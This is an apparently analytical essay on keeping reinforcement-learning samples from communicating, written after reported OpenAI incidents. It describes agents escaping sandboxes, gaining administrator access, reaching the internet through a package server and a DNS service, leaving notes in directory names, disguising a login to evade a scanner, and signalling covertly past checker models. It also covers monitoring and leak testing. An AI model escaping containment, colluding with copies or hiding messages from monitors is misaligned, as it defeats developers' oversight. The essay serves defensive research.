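A firewall controls which network addresses a sample can contact. The strictest kind blocks every address except those on a short list, which stops sandboxes from connecting to each other and keeps samples off outside websites. Samples can still reach whatever is on the list. On September 20, an OpenAI agent had to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tool returned nothing useful. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the agent discovered that the service for looking up website addresses forwarded queries to the internet,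 and used it to question a public chatbot. OpenAI responded with blocks at two independent layers and a list of approved lookups.

When a sample finishes, crashes or is discarded by the trainer, the developer should destroy its virtual machine and storage, cancel its credentials and stop any programs it left running. Deletion keeps later samples from finding the notes in that sandbox, but they could still find copies left elsewhere. The keys that let agents regain administrator access on July 19 were in a part of the package server that required no login.

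### Why cutting off the internet is not enough

A firewall at the edge of a developer's network can't stop one sample from saving a note on an internal server for another to read, because it inspects only traffic that enters or leaves the network. A rule against connections between sandboxes doesn't help either, because each sandbox connects only to the server, which the rules allow. If 1,200 sandboxes shared one server, every sample could pass a note to any of the other 1,199.

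OpenAI calls this kind of indirect route to the internet *transitive* access. One of the agents that took control of its virtual machine in July then tried to go online, but the network controls blocked the connection. The agent reached the internet through the package server instead, because the controls allowed it to connect to that server, which could reach places the agent couldn't reach directly.

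To limit contact between samples, a developer has to check what each permitted service stores and which samples can use it. The developer can then give every sample its own copy of the service, or partition a single service so that each login gives access only to its own activity, including in file listings and error messages.

Taking samples offline can create a new shared service. OpenAI's offline environment gives agents a stored copy of the web to browse. According to Tom's Hardware, when red-teaming agents looked for ways to communicate inside this environment, the channels they found included the offline web's own cache of security certificates.

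### What the July rebuild missed

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI repaired the package server by removing the shared login, blocking the parts of the server that agents had used to gain administrator access, and restricting the kinds of request agents could make. The repair seemed to work at first. OpenAI's timeline lists three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on July 6, all of which failed. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8 agents had found new ways to reach both the internet and each other.

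The repair partly worked, because agents that got tokens without logging in couldn't turn them into administrator access. The agents regained that access on July 13 through a different flaw.

The message board didn't require administrator access, because agents could still create directories and list the ones other agents had created. Kemmerer's table of everything programs share would have included directory names. But the responders were dealing with a break-in, and creating a directory doesn't look like an attack.

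Even if a developer closes each route between samples fairly reliably, the chance of a leak can be large. If there are six routes and each independently has a 95% chance of being closed, the chance that all six are closed is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so samples could still communicate about a quarter of the time. If the developer adds a second, independent barrier of the same quality to every route, the chance that a given route is open falls to 0.25%, and the chance that at least one is open falls to about 1.5%.

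The second figure is correct only if the barriers fail independently. If a virtual machine and a firewall both allow traffic to the same package server, a weakness in that server lets a sample bypass both.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI made its most drastic changes in the days after July 20, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. According to its technical report, the company removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. It required every workload on its research sandbox platform to run in a *microVM*, a lightweight virtual machine, and at first blocked all outbound network access from these machines. It also cut the platform off from the package server, then removed the server from the platform. Removing the server closed that one channel more completely than any of the earlier restrictions had.

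The wider program took longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) says that the company had defined stronger requirements and started to implement them. These cover model-written code and any software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. OpenAI had already reconfigured its systems to remove potentially vulnerable shared services, but a significant number of workloads for Astra, its next leading model, remained paused until engineers could move them to the new environment.

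The technical report followed in late August. It lists its measures under the heading "Changes made," although the wording shows that much of the work was still in progress:

| Change | Status in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Package server removed from the research sandbox platform | Finished |
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code | Required |
| Ban on direct or indirect internet access for high-risk workloads, apart from an approved cache | In force |
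| Two independent layers of network isolation for those workloads | Described as in place |
| Narrower outbound access across all research clusters | Under way |
| Other shared services isolated, restricted or replaced | Under way |
| Extra sensors on the host machines | Under way |
| Regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own defenses | Tools in development |
| A company-wide tool for halting evaluations | In development |

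Network isolation has two layers, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, the group of machines that runs the sandboxes. An agent that takes over its sandbox should therefore still be restricted by the cluster's layer. This is an improvement on July, provided neither layer makes an exception for a service that samples can misuse.

The unfinished work on shared services matters most for keeping samples apart. OpenAI had removed some of these services by August 18, but according to the later report, those still reachable "are being isolated, restricted, or replaced." The strictest rules also covered only high-risk or untrusted workloads. Other workloads could still get access to the internet cache, including live pages, case by case.

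OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on August 28, after putting the new requirements in place. The address-lookup service failed 23 days later. By November 18, OpenAI was describing another layer for frontier training, a perimeter that cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. According to Diario TI, some outside connections remain because staff need them to run and monitor experiments.

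These descriptions come almost entirely from OpenAI, and outsiders have confirmed only part of them. According to Diario TI, external evaluators warned in October that they had not verified all the fixes.

### Do developers forbid contact between samples?

OpenAI now has a nearly explicit rule. Its offline environment allows communication only between authorized agents, and its red-teaming agents try to contact agents that the company means to keep separate.

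The August technical report says OpenAI was developing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, and one example is "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination." The phrase covers samples that run together and samples that leave notes for a later run. But the list concerns how staff respond after contact, and the part of the report on preventing breaches is mostly about access to the internet and other systems. *Path to Astra* mentions isolation and network controls but doesn't discuss contact between samples.

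OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, could strengthen such a rule. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. That documentation would naturally include evidence that samples can't communicate with one another. The guidelines come close to recommending that developers collect this evidence, since they advise attacking every service a model could touch.

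Some measures in Anthropic's August post on alignment and security would narrow the channels for communication between samples, though the post does not set a limit on it. The company blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, has retired some shared internal services, and requires the remaining ones to verify each other's identity before communicating. For cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic asks that the sandbox's only outside connection be to the model. If an evaluator followed this strictly, agents would have no shared package server to write to.

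Anthropic's emphasis on the internet makes sense given its own incidents. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems because a third party's test environment had internet access by mistake. Those incidents had little to do with samples contacting each other. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet in October. That would stop samples from communicating through outside websites, but not through an internal server.

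A developer can also put the rule in the prompt. Anthropic recommends that evaluators state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," and avoid claims about the environment that might be false. A developer could similarly instruct the model not to contact other agents. This wouldn't block communication, but it would make clear that leaving a note for another sample was a breach.

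### Testing for leaks

A developer can use a harmless marker, such as a long random string that would never occur by chance, to look for channels between sandboxes. A test program saves the marker everywhere one sandbox can write, and a second program in another sandbox searches everything it can read. If the second program finds the marker, the sandboxes share a channel. The developer then deletes the first sandbox and searches again from a new one to see whether any copy of the marker survived.

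If 100 sandboxes each save a different marker and search for the other 99, a single test covers 9,900 sender-receiver pairs. Wide coverage is useful because settings vary. OpenAI's network rules, for example, differed between datasets. If one pair in 1,000 had an open channel, a developer would need to check about 3,000 pairs at random to have a 95% chance of finding one.

A search that finds nothing may be broken, so the developer should first open a channel on purpose and confirm that the search finds the marker. The search also has to cover more than file contents, because agents had put the July messages in directory names.

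Markers don't reveal timing channels, because these channels store nothing. To test for them, the developer can run a heavy workload in one sandbox during randomly chosen seconds and use response times in another to guess, for each second, whether the workload was running. Guessing right 55% of the time is barely better than chance, but over 1,000 seconds it would seldom happen by luck. By the capacity formula for noisy channels, that accuracy corresponds to about 0.007 bits a second, or 26 bits an hour, so a 128-bit password could pass between the sandboxes in about five hours.

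Fixed tests find only the channels their designers thought of, so developers also ask models to search for others. In OpenAI's autumn exercise, teams of agents attacked purpose-built copies of the company's research infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents received source code, configuration details and notes on possible weaknesses, and used hundreds of billions of tokens. Other tests gave an agent complete control of the machine hosting its sandbox, with no monitors, and checked whether the outer layers still kept it off the internet. The September guidelines recommend using checkpoints from the training run, subject to a safety analysis, so that the attacker is about as capable as the model the sandbox must contain.

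Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to have the model test its sandbox before each cybersecurity evaluation. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape under close human supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This tests whether one model can escape. Testing whether samples can contact each other would require running at least two copies and asking them to exchange a marker.

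A clean result applies only to the system as it was when tested. OpenAI warns in its technical report that gaps often appear by accident, sometimes through seemingly unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks. OpenAI now attacks its own containment continuously, and according to Tom's Hardware the results feed into the safety cases used to decide whether training and evaluation go ahead. Tests on a copy of the infrastructure can miss a mistake that exists only in the original, so a developer also needs to run the harmless marker test in the live environment, ideally after every change to a service that samples share.

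## What do the restrictions cost research?

Almost everything a developer does to keep samples apart takes engineers' time, including testing for leaks after every change to a shared service. This work and the delays it causes are the most visible burden on research. Restrictions can also remove tools and caches that samples relied on, give a model less practice at teamwork, and make new experimental designs harder to try. OpenAI has publicly described its delays, but only as part of a much larger program. Evidence on lost teamwork comes mainly from studies of what agents gain by communicating.

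### What OpenAI paused

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly," then went through the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely restart. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes. Several other pauses overlapped with this one:

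| What OpenAI paused | How long the pause lasted | What OpenAI did before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | Varied; some workloads still needed upgrades in late August | Reviewed each workload |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its research environments, and extended monitoring |
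| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on August 26 | Ran smaller experiments to check the model's behavior and the safeguards |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | Many workloads were still waiting on August 18 | Moved workloads to the new environment |

The two-week figure applies only to the second row. OpenAI also reassigned staff to security, safety and alignment work, which presumably slowed other projects that it never formally paused. It moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, so other research probably waited longer.

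OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research," but it gives no figures for money, engineers or workloads. No earlier episode is available for comparison either, since Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

### Why the cost is hard to divide

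One of OpenAI's two reasons for the pauses involved a message board. The other was Astra, which the company thought by August 7 might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. According to Fortune, an existing company policy had committed it to a pause at that threshold. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." Some of the delay would therefore have happened even if agents had never left notes for each other.

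Even if OpenAI had allowed samples to communicate and had only wanted to keep them inside their sandboxes and off the internet, it would still have needed stronger virtual machines, network blocks and more monitoring. It could have skipped some of the work on separating shared services, but not all of it, because the package server had given agents a route to the internet as well as a way to exchange messages.

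If a ten-week job serves two purposes and would still take ten weeks if the developer dropped either one, there is no correct way to split the time between them. Limits on contact between samples may have added fairly little to the work OpenAI had to do anyway, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

### Slower sandboxes and missing packages

Isolation can also slow down training after engineers have finished building it. Chen and colleagues calculate a system's rate of producing samples by dividing the number running at once by the time each one takes. In four of their training jobs, the trainer spent between 30% and 74% of its time waiting for samples, so slower samples would have slowed training.

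Suppose a sample lasts 20 minutes and makes 51 tool calls, the average that one of those jobs reached. If stronger isolation adds 30 seconds to the launch and one second to each tool call, the sample takes 81 seconds longer. With the same number of samples running at once, the cluster produces about 6% fewer an hour. I made up the added delays because Chen and colleagues did not measure isolation, but a developer could measure them in an afternoon.

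Shared caches save time and network traffic. In the Qwen3 job described earlier, each training step started about 1,280 samples across 32 problems. If every sample downloaded its own 500-megabyte copy of the packages it needed, the downloads would total about 640 gigabytes per step. With one copy per problem, they would total 16 gigabytes. A read-only store that the developer fills in advance keeps nearly all of this saving, but it can't supply a package the developer didn't include. A sample that needs such a package may have no approved way to get it.

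Deleting sandboxes promptly can also waste work. In one of Chen and colleagues' jobs, the system set aside slow, unfinished samples and resumed them in a later batch so that they would not hold up the others. Resuming a sample requires its sandbox, so destroying all sandboxes at the end of a batch would lose the unfinished work. The developer could instead keep these sandboxes and allow each to be reopened only by the sample that started in it.

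### How removing a tool can encourage probing

A missing tool can make a task impossible, and samples with impossible tasks are the most likely to look for a way around their restrictions. OpenAI's agents did this in May 2026 when they couldn't reach files they needed.

Whether removing a tool reduces unapproved contact depends on how many samples get stuck and how likely each stuck sample is to find another route. Suppose 100 samples in a batch get stuck and 1% of them find a way to contact another sample, which is one breach per batch on average. The developer then removes the package server, and 1,000 samples get stuck because they can't install what they need.

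If the removal also leaves each stuck sample with only a 0.05% chance of finding a route, the average falls to half a breach. But if other routes remain and the chance falls only to 0.5%, the average rises to five. Training would then reinforce whichever workarounds succeeded, as it does with any impossible task.

A developer can avoid much of this by checking the tasks before removing the tool. If a task has a known solution, a program can run that solution in the new sandbox and flag the task if the solution no longer works. A task without a known solution is harder to check. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

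If stopping always earned half as much as success, a sample with a 40% chance of solving a sound task would earn more on average by stopping. The grader therefore needs an independent way to tell which tasks are broken, so that it rewards stopping only on those.

### What a team gains by communicating

An experiment from November 2026 comes closest to measuring the teamwork lost to the restrictions. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train teams of four copies of a small language model. Each agent had its own copy of the task and a fixed allowance of text. It could message its teammates and read their messages whenever it chose, and nobody assigned roles or a leader.

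Every member of a team received the same reward,

R = S × (1 − 0.25u),

where S is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, and u is the fraction of the team's total text allowance that it used. A successful team therefore earns between 0.75 and 1, with more for using less text. An agent can earn a reward by helping a teammate, which OpenAI's isolated samples could not normally do.

In one task, the agents searched a branching maze of 391 rooms for a single exit. A full search could take 780 moves, usually more than a single agent could make within its text allowance. The copies tended to try the doors in the order listed, so agents that couldn't communicate often searched the same rooms. Agents that could communicate claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished, which cut their repeated searching by nearly half.

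Disabling messages while keeping the shared reward lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points on mazes the agents had not seen in training. However, a developer who wanted isolated samples would normally train agents to work alone, rather than train a team that couldn't communicate.

Jha and colleagues also tested this by giving the solo agents the same training and text budgets as the team. The four-agent team still did better than four solo agents, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the team was ahead by about seven percentage points. I think these results give a fairer estimate of how much isolation reduces performance in the maze than the 19 points.

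Four communicating agents did nearly as well as six solo agents, and six communicating agents did nearly as well as eight solo ones. Without communication, it therefore took roughly a third to a half more agents to get a similar result. The advantage of communicating shrank in larger groups because solo agents also approached perfect success.

In the second task, each agent held one private number, and an agent had to submit the complete list in order. Isolated agents can't do this at all, so the task provides little evidence about how much isolation hurts performance on ordinary tasks. Teams with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct answer, the rate was 13%, and many agents stopped sending their numbers. Letting samples communicate may therefore do little to teach teamwork if they earn no reward for helping others. In the maze,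 where teammates' reports also helped each agent find the exit for itself, individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones.

The number task was also harder for larger teams. If each number has a 95% chance of reaching a given agent, an agent in a team of four receives all three of the others' numbers 86% of the time, but an agent in a team of sixteen receives all fifteen only 46% of the time. Every method that Jha and colleagues tried did poorly with sixteen agents.

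These results come from two artificial tasks, models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and one training run for each condition. The communication was also very different from that on OpenAI's message board. The trainer compared eight independent teams of four agents on each problem, and each team had its own private board, so only 48 of the 496 possible pairs of agents could communicate. If the teams could have copied from one another, their scores would have been much less useful for training. A ban on contact between teams would therefore not have hindered this experiment.

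Larger models do not necessarily use other agents well. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 can divide a job among parallel subagents. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models manage such groups, found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

*SwarmBench* calculates speedup by dividing the time the subagents' work would take in sequence by the time it actually took. Work that would take an hour in sequence but finishes in 20 minutes scores 3, even if two subagents did the same task. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the group did better than one agent would have. The study of shared codebases discussed earlier found that parallel coding agents did worse than a single agent.

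### Threads that read each other's text

*Group Think* (Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues, 2025) removed almost all the delay between agents by letting them read each other's text as they generated it. The researchers ran several threads of reasoning on one model, and before adding its next token, each thread could see every token the others had produced. They did not train the models to work this way.

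Tests of the method covered listing items, solving problems that divide into parts, and programming. They measured how much of each solution was complete after a given number of tokens per thread. With N threads, the model progressed roughly N times as fast as with one until the solution was nearly complete. On the programming problems, a single thread stayed far from a solution, while more than four threads often reached one.

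The N-fold speedup that Hsu and colleagues report is relative to a single thread. N threads produce N times as much text at each step, so the speedup saves waiting time without reducing the total amount of text. Hsu and colleagues also compared their method with threads that couldn't see each other, and that comparison would show what is lost by isolating threads.

In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) gave several copies of a model a shared cache, which holds the model's internal record of the text so far. About every thousand tokens, the system prompted one copy to check whether its work was redundant. The researchers tested the method with QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, on sets of five school mathematics questions and on a harder collection called LIMO. They compared it with a single thread, independent threads that voted on an answer, and a method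 that splits a problem into separate parts at the start.

Rodionov and colleagues report in a poster that four copies working together were up to 2.8 times faster than one, with accuracy at least as good. According to their project page, a single thread allowed 16,384 tokens reached 89.65% accuracy on 512 LIMO problems. At a 2.8-times speedup, four copies use about 43% more total running time than one copy working alone, which may be acceptable to someone waiting for an answer.

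The trade-off is less attractive in reinforcement learning. Hsu and colleagues recommend their method especially for personal devices, where a processor handling one request has a lot of unused capacity, but a training cluster already keeps its chips busy by running many samples at once. There, the method would probably help most with unusually long samples, which can delay the rest of their group.

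In both methods, all the threads work on a single attempt at one task, so they belong to the same sample. A developer can forbid communication between samples and still allow threads within a sample to share everything.

### Sharing samples after they finish

Models can also learn from one another's work without exchanging messages while they run. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico et al., 2025) presents a method in which learners, each training its own model, exchange finished samples and train on a mixture of their own and others'.

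Gensyn's *SAPO, Efficient LM Post-Training with Collective RL*, a summary from the company behind the method, reports that the best mixture in controlled experiments was four of a learner's own samples and four from others. This mixture earned a cumulative reward 94% higher than training without sharing. Using two of the learner's own samples and six from others made training unstable. In Gensyn's open demonstration, where thousands of volunteers contributed computing power, mid-ability models consistently did better with sharing, but stronger ones gained little. A developer of leading models might therefore not gain much either.

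*Cumulative reward* adds up the rewards from the whole of training, so a 94% increase doesn't mean the final model is almost twice as good. Suppose two learners both end with an average reward of 0.8, but one improves steadily from zero while the other reaches 0.8 almost at once and stays there. The fast learner collects nearly twice as much reward over the run. Faster learning still saves money, but whether sharing produced a better model can't be judged from this figure alone.

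A developer can also reuse its own old samples. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* studies systems that store samples and train on each one several times. It reports that a well-designed store can greatly reduce the computation spent generating new samples.

Both approaches are compatible with isolating samples while they run, because the trainer can read the stored samples without the sandboxes having access to them. But the developer has to check what it stores, because reusing a sample also reuses any cheating in it. If a sample succeeded with a copied password and the trainer used that sample four times, it would reinforce looking for passwords each time.

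### Three designs for one coding task

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to update an old program for a new version of a software library. The developer grades the model's work with hidden tests and can run up to 16 agents at once.

Under full isolation, each of the 16 agents works alone, with its own storage and read-only packages. In the second design, the developer splits the agents into four teams of four and gives each team a collaboration tool that records every message. The teams can't contact one another. In the third, all 16 agents can read and write the same storage, and agents on other tasks may be able to use it too.

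| | Full isolation | Logged tool within each team | Open shared storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that can communicate, out of 120 | 0 | 24 | 120 |
| Separate results for the trainer to compare | 16 | 4 | Uncertain, because any agent may have used another's work |
| Research it permits | Measuring and training what one agent can do | Training teamwork, comparing team sizes and rewards, testing responses to bad instructions | Studying how unplanned groups form and how discoveries or mistakes spread |
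| Research it rules out | Any study of live teamwork | Contact between teams or between tasks | Reliable scores for individual agents |
| Main practical drawback | Agents repeat one another's work | More agents for each result | Any agent can affect all the others |

Researchers can still do most of the team research described above with the logged tool. Every message has to pass through the developer's software anyway, so recording it should add little overhead. The developer can also turn the tool off for some teams and measure the difference, which is much harder with shared storage that agents may use in unexpected ways.

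Training agents in teams takes more agents than training them individually, because each team gives the trainer only one result to compare. With four agents per team, getting 16 results takes 64 agents. The developer would need the extra agents whether or not the teams could contact one another.

Some useful research requires letting agents communicate in ways that might go wrong. OpenAI is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions. A fully isolated sample would never receive such an instruction from another agent, although the developer could write fake ones. Researchers studying how a false belief spreads through hundreds of agents would probably need something like the open storage in the third design.

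Researchers can do that research in a sealed cluster, with agents from outside normal training runs. Abrahamsson and colleagues did this on a small scale in their shared-store experiment. A sealed experiment with 1,200 agents would cost far more, and researchers would have to decide in advance to run it. They would lose the chance to notice something unexpected in a run already under way.

Restrictions also limit which new forms of organization researchers can try. Jha and colleagues argue that a structure people design is only a guess about how agents should work together, and that agents can learn a better one. The logged tool allows much of this learning, because it controls who can talk to whom but doesn't assign roles or specify what agents say. It wouldn't let agents choose their own teams or carry notes from one task to the next.

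A developer could approve such features case by case, but if each review took two weeks, a researcher who tried ten designs in sequence would spend 20 weeks waiting. Approving a family of designs at once, with fixed limits on membership and storage, would avoid much of that delay.

### How to measure the cost

Nobody seems to have directly measured and published how much limits on contact between samples hinder research. Jha and colleagues made a careful comparison, but their small models worked on tasks with no package servers or other shared infrastructure to protect. OpenAI's delays happened in a real research program, which had no version without the limits for comparison.

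A direct test would train copies of the same model under each of the three designs. All the copies would get the same coding tasks, token budgets, virtual machines, internet blocks and monitoring, so that only the permitted contact differed. The experiment would run in a sealed cluster, since one design lets agents share whatever they find.

During training, the researchers would record the engineering hours each design needed, the number of samples it completed per hour and the tasks it made impossible. They would also count attempts at unapproved contact, to find out whether the restrictions encouraged probing. After training, they would test every model on new tasks, first alone and then in teams with a logged tool. They wouldn't rely on training scores, because agents with shared storage might have copied answers.

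They would need to repeat the training many times, because two runs with identical settings can produce models of different quality. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs needed for each design is roughly

n = 16 × (s / d)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the final scores between identical runs and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. If both are two percentage points, they need about 16 runs per design, or 48 in total. A difference of five points would take only a few runs per design. A small cost would therefore be expensive to measure, although a large one should show up fairly quickly.

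With much less effort, OpenAI could publish how long each workload was paused and which requirement caused the pause, which would at least separate the delays specific to Astra from the rest. Any developer could also run the same tasks with shared services one day and separate copies the next, alternating daily, and count how many samples finished. This would show how much isolation slows the cluster down, though not how it affects teamwork.

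## Can samples coordinate anyway, and which other safeguards help?

Two copies of a model can produce the same idea at the same time without communicating. If that were enough for them to work together, separating package servers and closing network routes would achieve very little. Game theorists have a simple way to test how well players who can't communicate can coordinate through shared habits.

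### Matching without a message

Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win if they name the same one. Players who choose at random match 1% of the time. People often do much better, because numbers such as 1, 50 and 100 stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*.

If each copy of a model names the number *i* with probability pᵢ, two copies match with probability

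M = p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₀₀².

Suppose training has left the model with a 70% chance of naming one number and a 20% chance of naming another. Two copies then name the same number about 53% of the time, even with no information about each other.

Parallel samples would match every time if they had the same prompt and the developer turned off the randomness in how the model picks its words. But developers leave it on during training because they want varied attempts to compare, and samples on different tasks have different prompts.

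In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) measured how often real models choose the same answer. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and ran each question 90 times per model. In one version the models could pick freely, and in another they earned points only by matching an unseen partner. The score is the chance of a match multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1, and a score of 2.5 on a five-option question means that half of all pairs match.

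| Players | Amsterdam, free choice | Amsterdam, trying to match | Nottingham, free choice | Nottingham, trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

When people tried to match, their scores rose by 65% in Amsterdam and 82% in Nottingham. The models' scores rose by only 8% to 13%, because they already matched fairly often without trying. Most of their coordination therefore seems to come from similar habits rather than working out what a partner would do. Giving one model more room to reason didn't help. It often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option, which was useless because the researchers had shuffled the list.

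The scores pool three Llama models and two Qwen models, so they don't measure exact copies. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family matched much better than a mixed group, and exact copies might match even better.

A hint in the prompt can also help models coordinate much more often. One question asked models to choose from five times of the week. When the prompt told them that they and their partner came from Nottingham, they nearly always chose Saturday night, and pairs matched about 95% of the time. Parallel samples may share pages of instructions, and any line could serve as a hint.

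How much this matters depends on how many copies have to agree. If each copy independently makes the same choice 95% of the time, three reviewers will all make it 86% of the time, but fifty will do so only 8% of the time. A majority is much easier to reach: if each of 1,001 copies independently has a 60% chance of choosing an option, that option will almost certainly win a vote. So shared weights are a serious problem for a developer who relies on copies to check each other, even if the copies can't communicate.

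### What a copy can't guess

In another version of the game, someone draws the number at random and shows it to one player, and the other player has to name it. Without a message, the second player succeeds 1% of the time, however similar the two are, because the number didn't come from their shared habits. A seven-bit message is enough to guarantee success.

Most of what OpenAI's agents traded in July was like the drawn number, in that a copy couldn't work it out just by thinking the way another copy thinks. Examples include a stranger's password and the fact that a grader had just started running somewhere else. Copies can sometimes make the same discovery separately, as two agents did on July 9 when they each took control of the machines around their sandboxes. But each copy has to repeat the work, and those that run out of time get nothing from those that succeeded.

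Messages may help with coordination even when the choice is simple. One-word messages made four models far more likely to cooperate in the stag hunt described earlier.

Shared habits and a very weak channel can be more dangerous together than either is alone. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) imagines a program that handles a customer's private records and could hide information in the exact amount of the bill it sends to its owner. Nothing would lead an ordinary program to pick out the most damaging fact in the records. But two capable agents might both see, without discussing it, that the fact worth leaking is whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, which the bill could convey with a single yes or no.

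It follows that a limit on how much information can pass doesn't always limit the harm. Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would restore the connection:

- the sender isn't choosing what to leak strategically;
- the two parties lack the common ground to settle on the same harmful fact;
- the channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains.

The last condition is hard to meet for a yes-or-no fact. Such a fact contains at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits if the answer is yes 1% of the time. Over a 128-hour run, a channel that carried one bit an hour could pass either one 128-bit password or 128 separate yes-or-no answers.

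The argument is purely theoretical, and it assumes agents that already know what they want to do together. The July agents mostly didn't know this, and they had to find out how the grader worked, build tools and test them. That took tens of thousands of messages and far more data than a faint signal could carry, so a tight limit on communication would have stopped most of it. But one agent told another to go ahead on Hugging Face's systems with the single word "GO," and the limit might not have stopped that message.

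### Does a ban drive communication out of sight?

A developer can read an open message board, so a ban may make things worse if it only moves the same conversation somewhere the developer can't read.

Some evidence supports this worry. After OpenAI restricted its package server, the agents moved their notes into directory names. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clearer case involving a single agent. A scanner blocked the agent from using a login, so the agent disguised the login to get past it. The agent explained what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so it was hiding the login only from the scanner. But the block still led to a less visible version of the same behavior.

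Most models tested so far are worse at sending hidden messages than open ones. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) gave one copy of a model two words and told it which was the target. That copy described both words, and an isolated second copy had to identify the target from the descriptions. A word pair counted as a success only if the second copy was right whichever word was the target, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Five of the seven models scored above 90% when they could signal openly. When the signal also had to go undetected by a separate checking model, six of the seven scored between 5% and 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 92%.

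The game made coordination easier than it would be in practice, because both copies were given the rules and the second was told to look for a signal. The checker was also a fairly weak model, and Shirnin and Kudelya warn that their scores are not a definitive measure of concealment. Each round carried only one bit, so a 128-bit password would take at least 128 rounds. Still, a developer can't assume concealment will stay difficult, since one of the seven models already concealed its signals easily.

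A different model did worse at reading the descriptions than a copy of the writer did. When the writer and reader were different models, scores ranged from 40% to 83% on 30 word pairs that three of the models had already handled successfully with their own copies. Mixing models therefore weakens this kind of signaling but doesn't eliminate it.

Whether a ban backfires depends on how many exchanges it prevents and how many of the rest go unseen. Suppose samples make 100 exchanges on an open board and a monitor catches 90, leaving ten unseen. A ban cuts the exchanges to 20, but the monitor catches only six of them, leaving 14 unseen. The ban has then added four unseen exchanges, but the samples still share much less if each hidden exchange carries a sentence and each open one could carry a program. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

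Another answer to the objection is to give samples a channel that the developer can read, such as OpenAI's collaboration tool. With a logged tool, the developer can see which samples are communicating, keep their messages and end the conversation. Samples that can get help openly also have less reason to look for a hidden channel.

That last claim is plausible but untested. OpenAI found improvised channels in runs where the tool was switched off, but hasn't published how often agents use such channels when the tool is on. OpenAI also believes agents learned to contact strangers partly by training with the tool, which counts against the claim. And no developer would approve a tool for swapping test answers, so agents that wanted answers would still have a motive to use other channels.

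A narrower channel might avoid these problems. In the first note on the training board, an agent asked for a missing file. If the agent could have sent that request to the developer, a person or a separate program could have supplied the file or withdrawn the task, and no other sample would have needed to see the request.

Hidden communication would also weaken some of the developer's tests. An investigator can look for a secret channel by posing as one of the agents and seeing whether another replies. Schroeder de Witt points out that this test stops working once agents can prove who they are to one another. The July agents began signing messages about a month after he published his note. The signatures made the agents harder to impersonate, but a developer could still have read every signed message.

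### Monitoring the samples

Reading the messages of thousands of agents requires other AI models. OpenAI describes a monitor that works in stages. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity each time it generates a token, which takes little enough compute that they can run constantly. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and read the agent's reasoning and actions, including how they fit together in sequence. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

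This reverses the burden of proof from June, when staff investigating an alarm about network scanning found the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. For Astra, the requirement also covers all other use with tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a cluster that only generated and monitored samples would produce about 17% fewer samples than it would without monitoring. This overhead is substantial and recurs on every run, unlike the engineering work of isolating a server.

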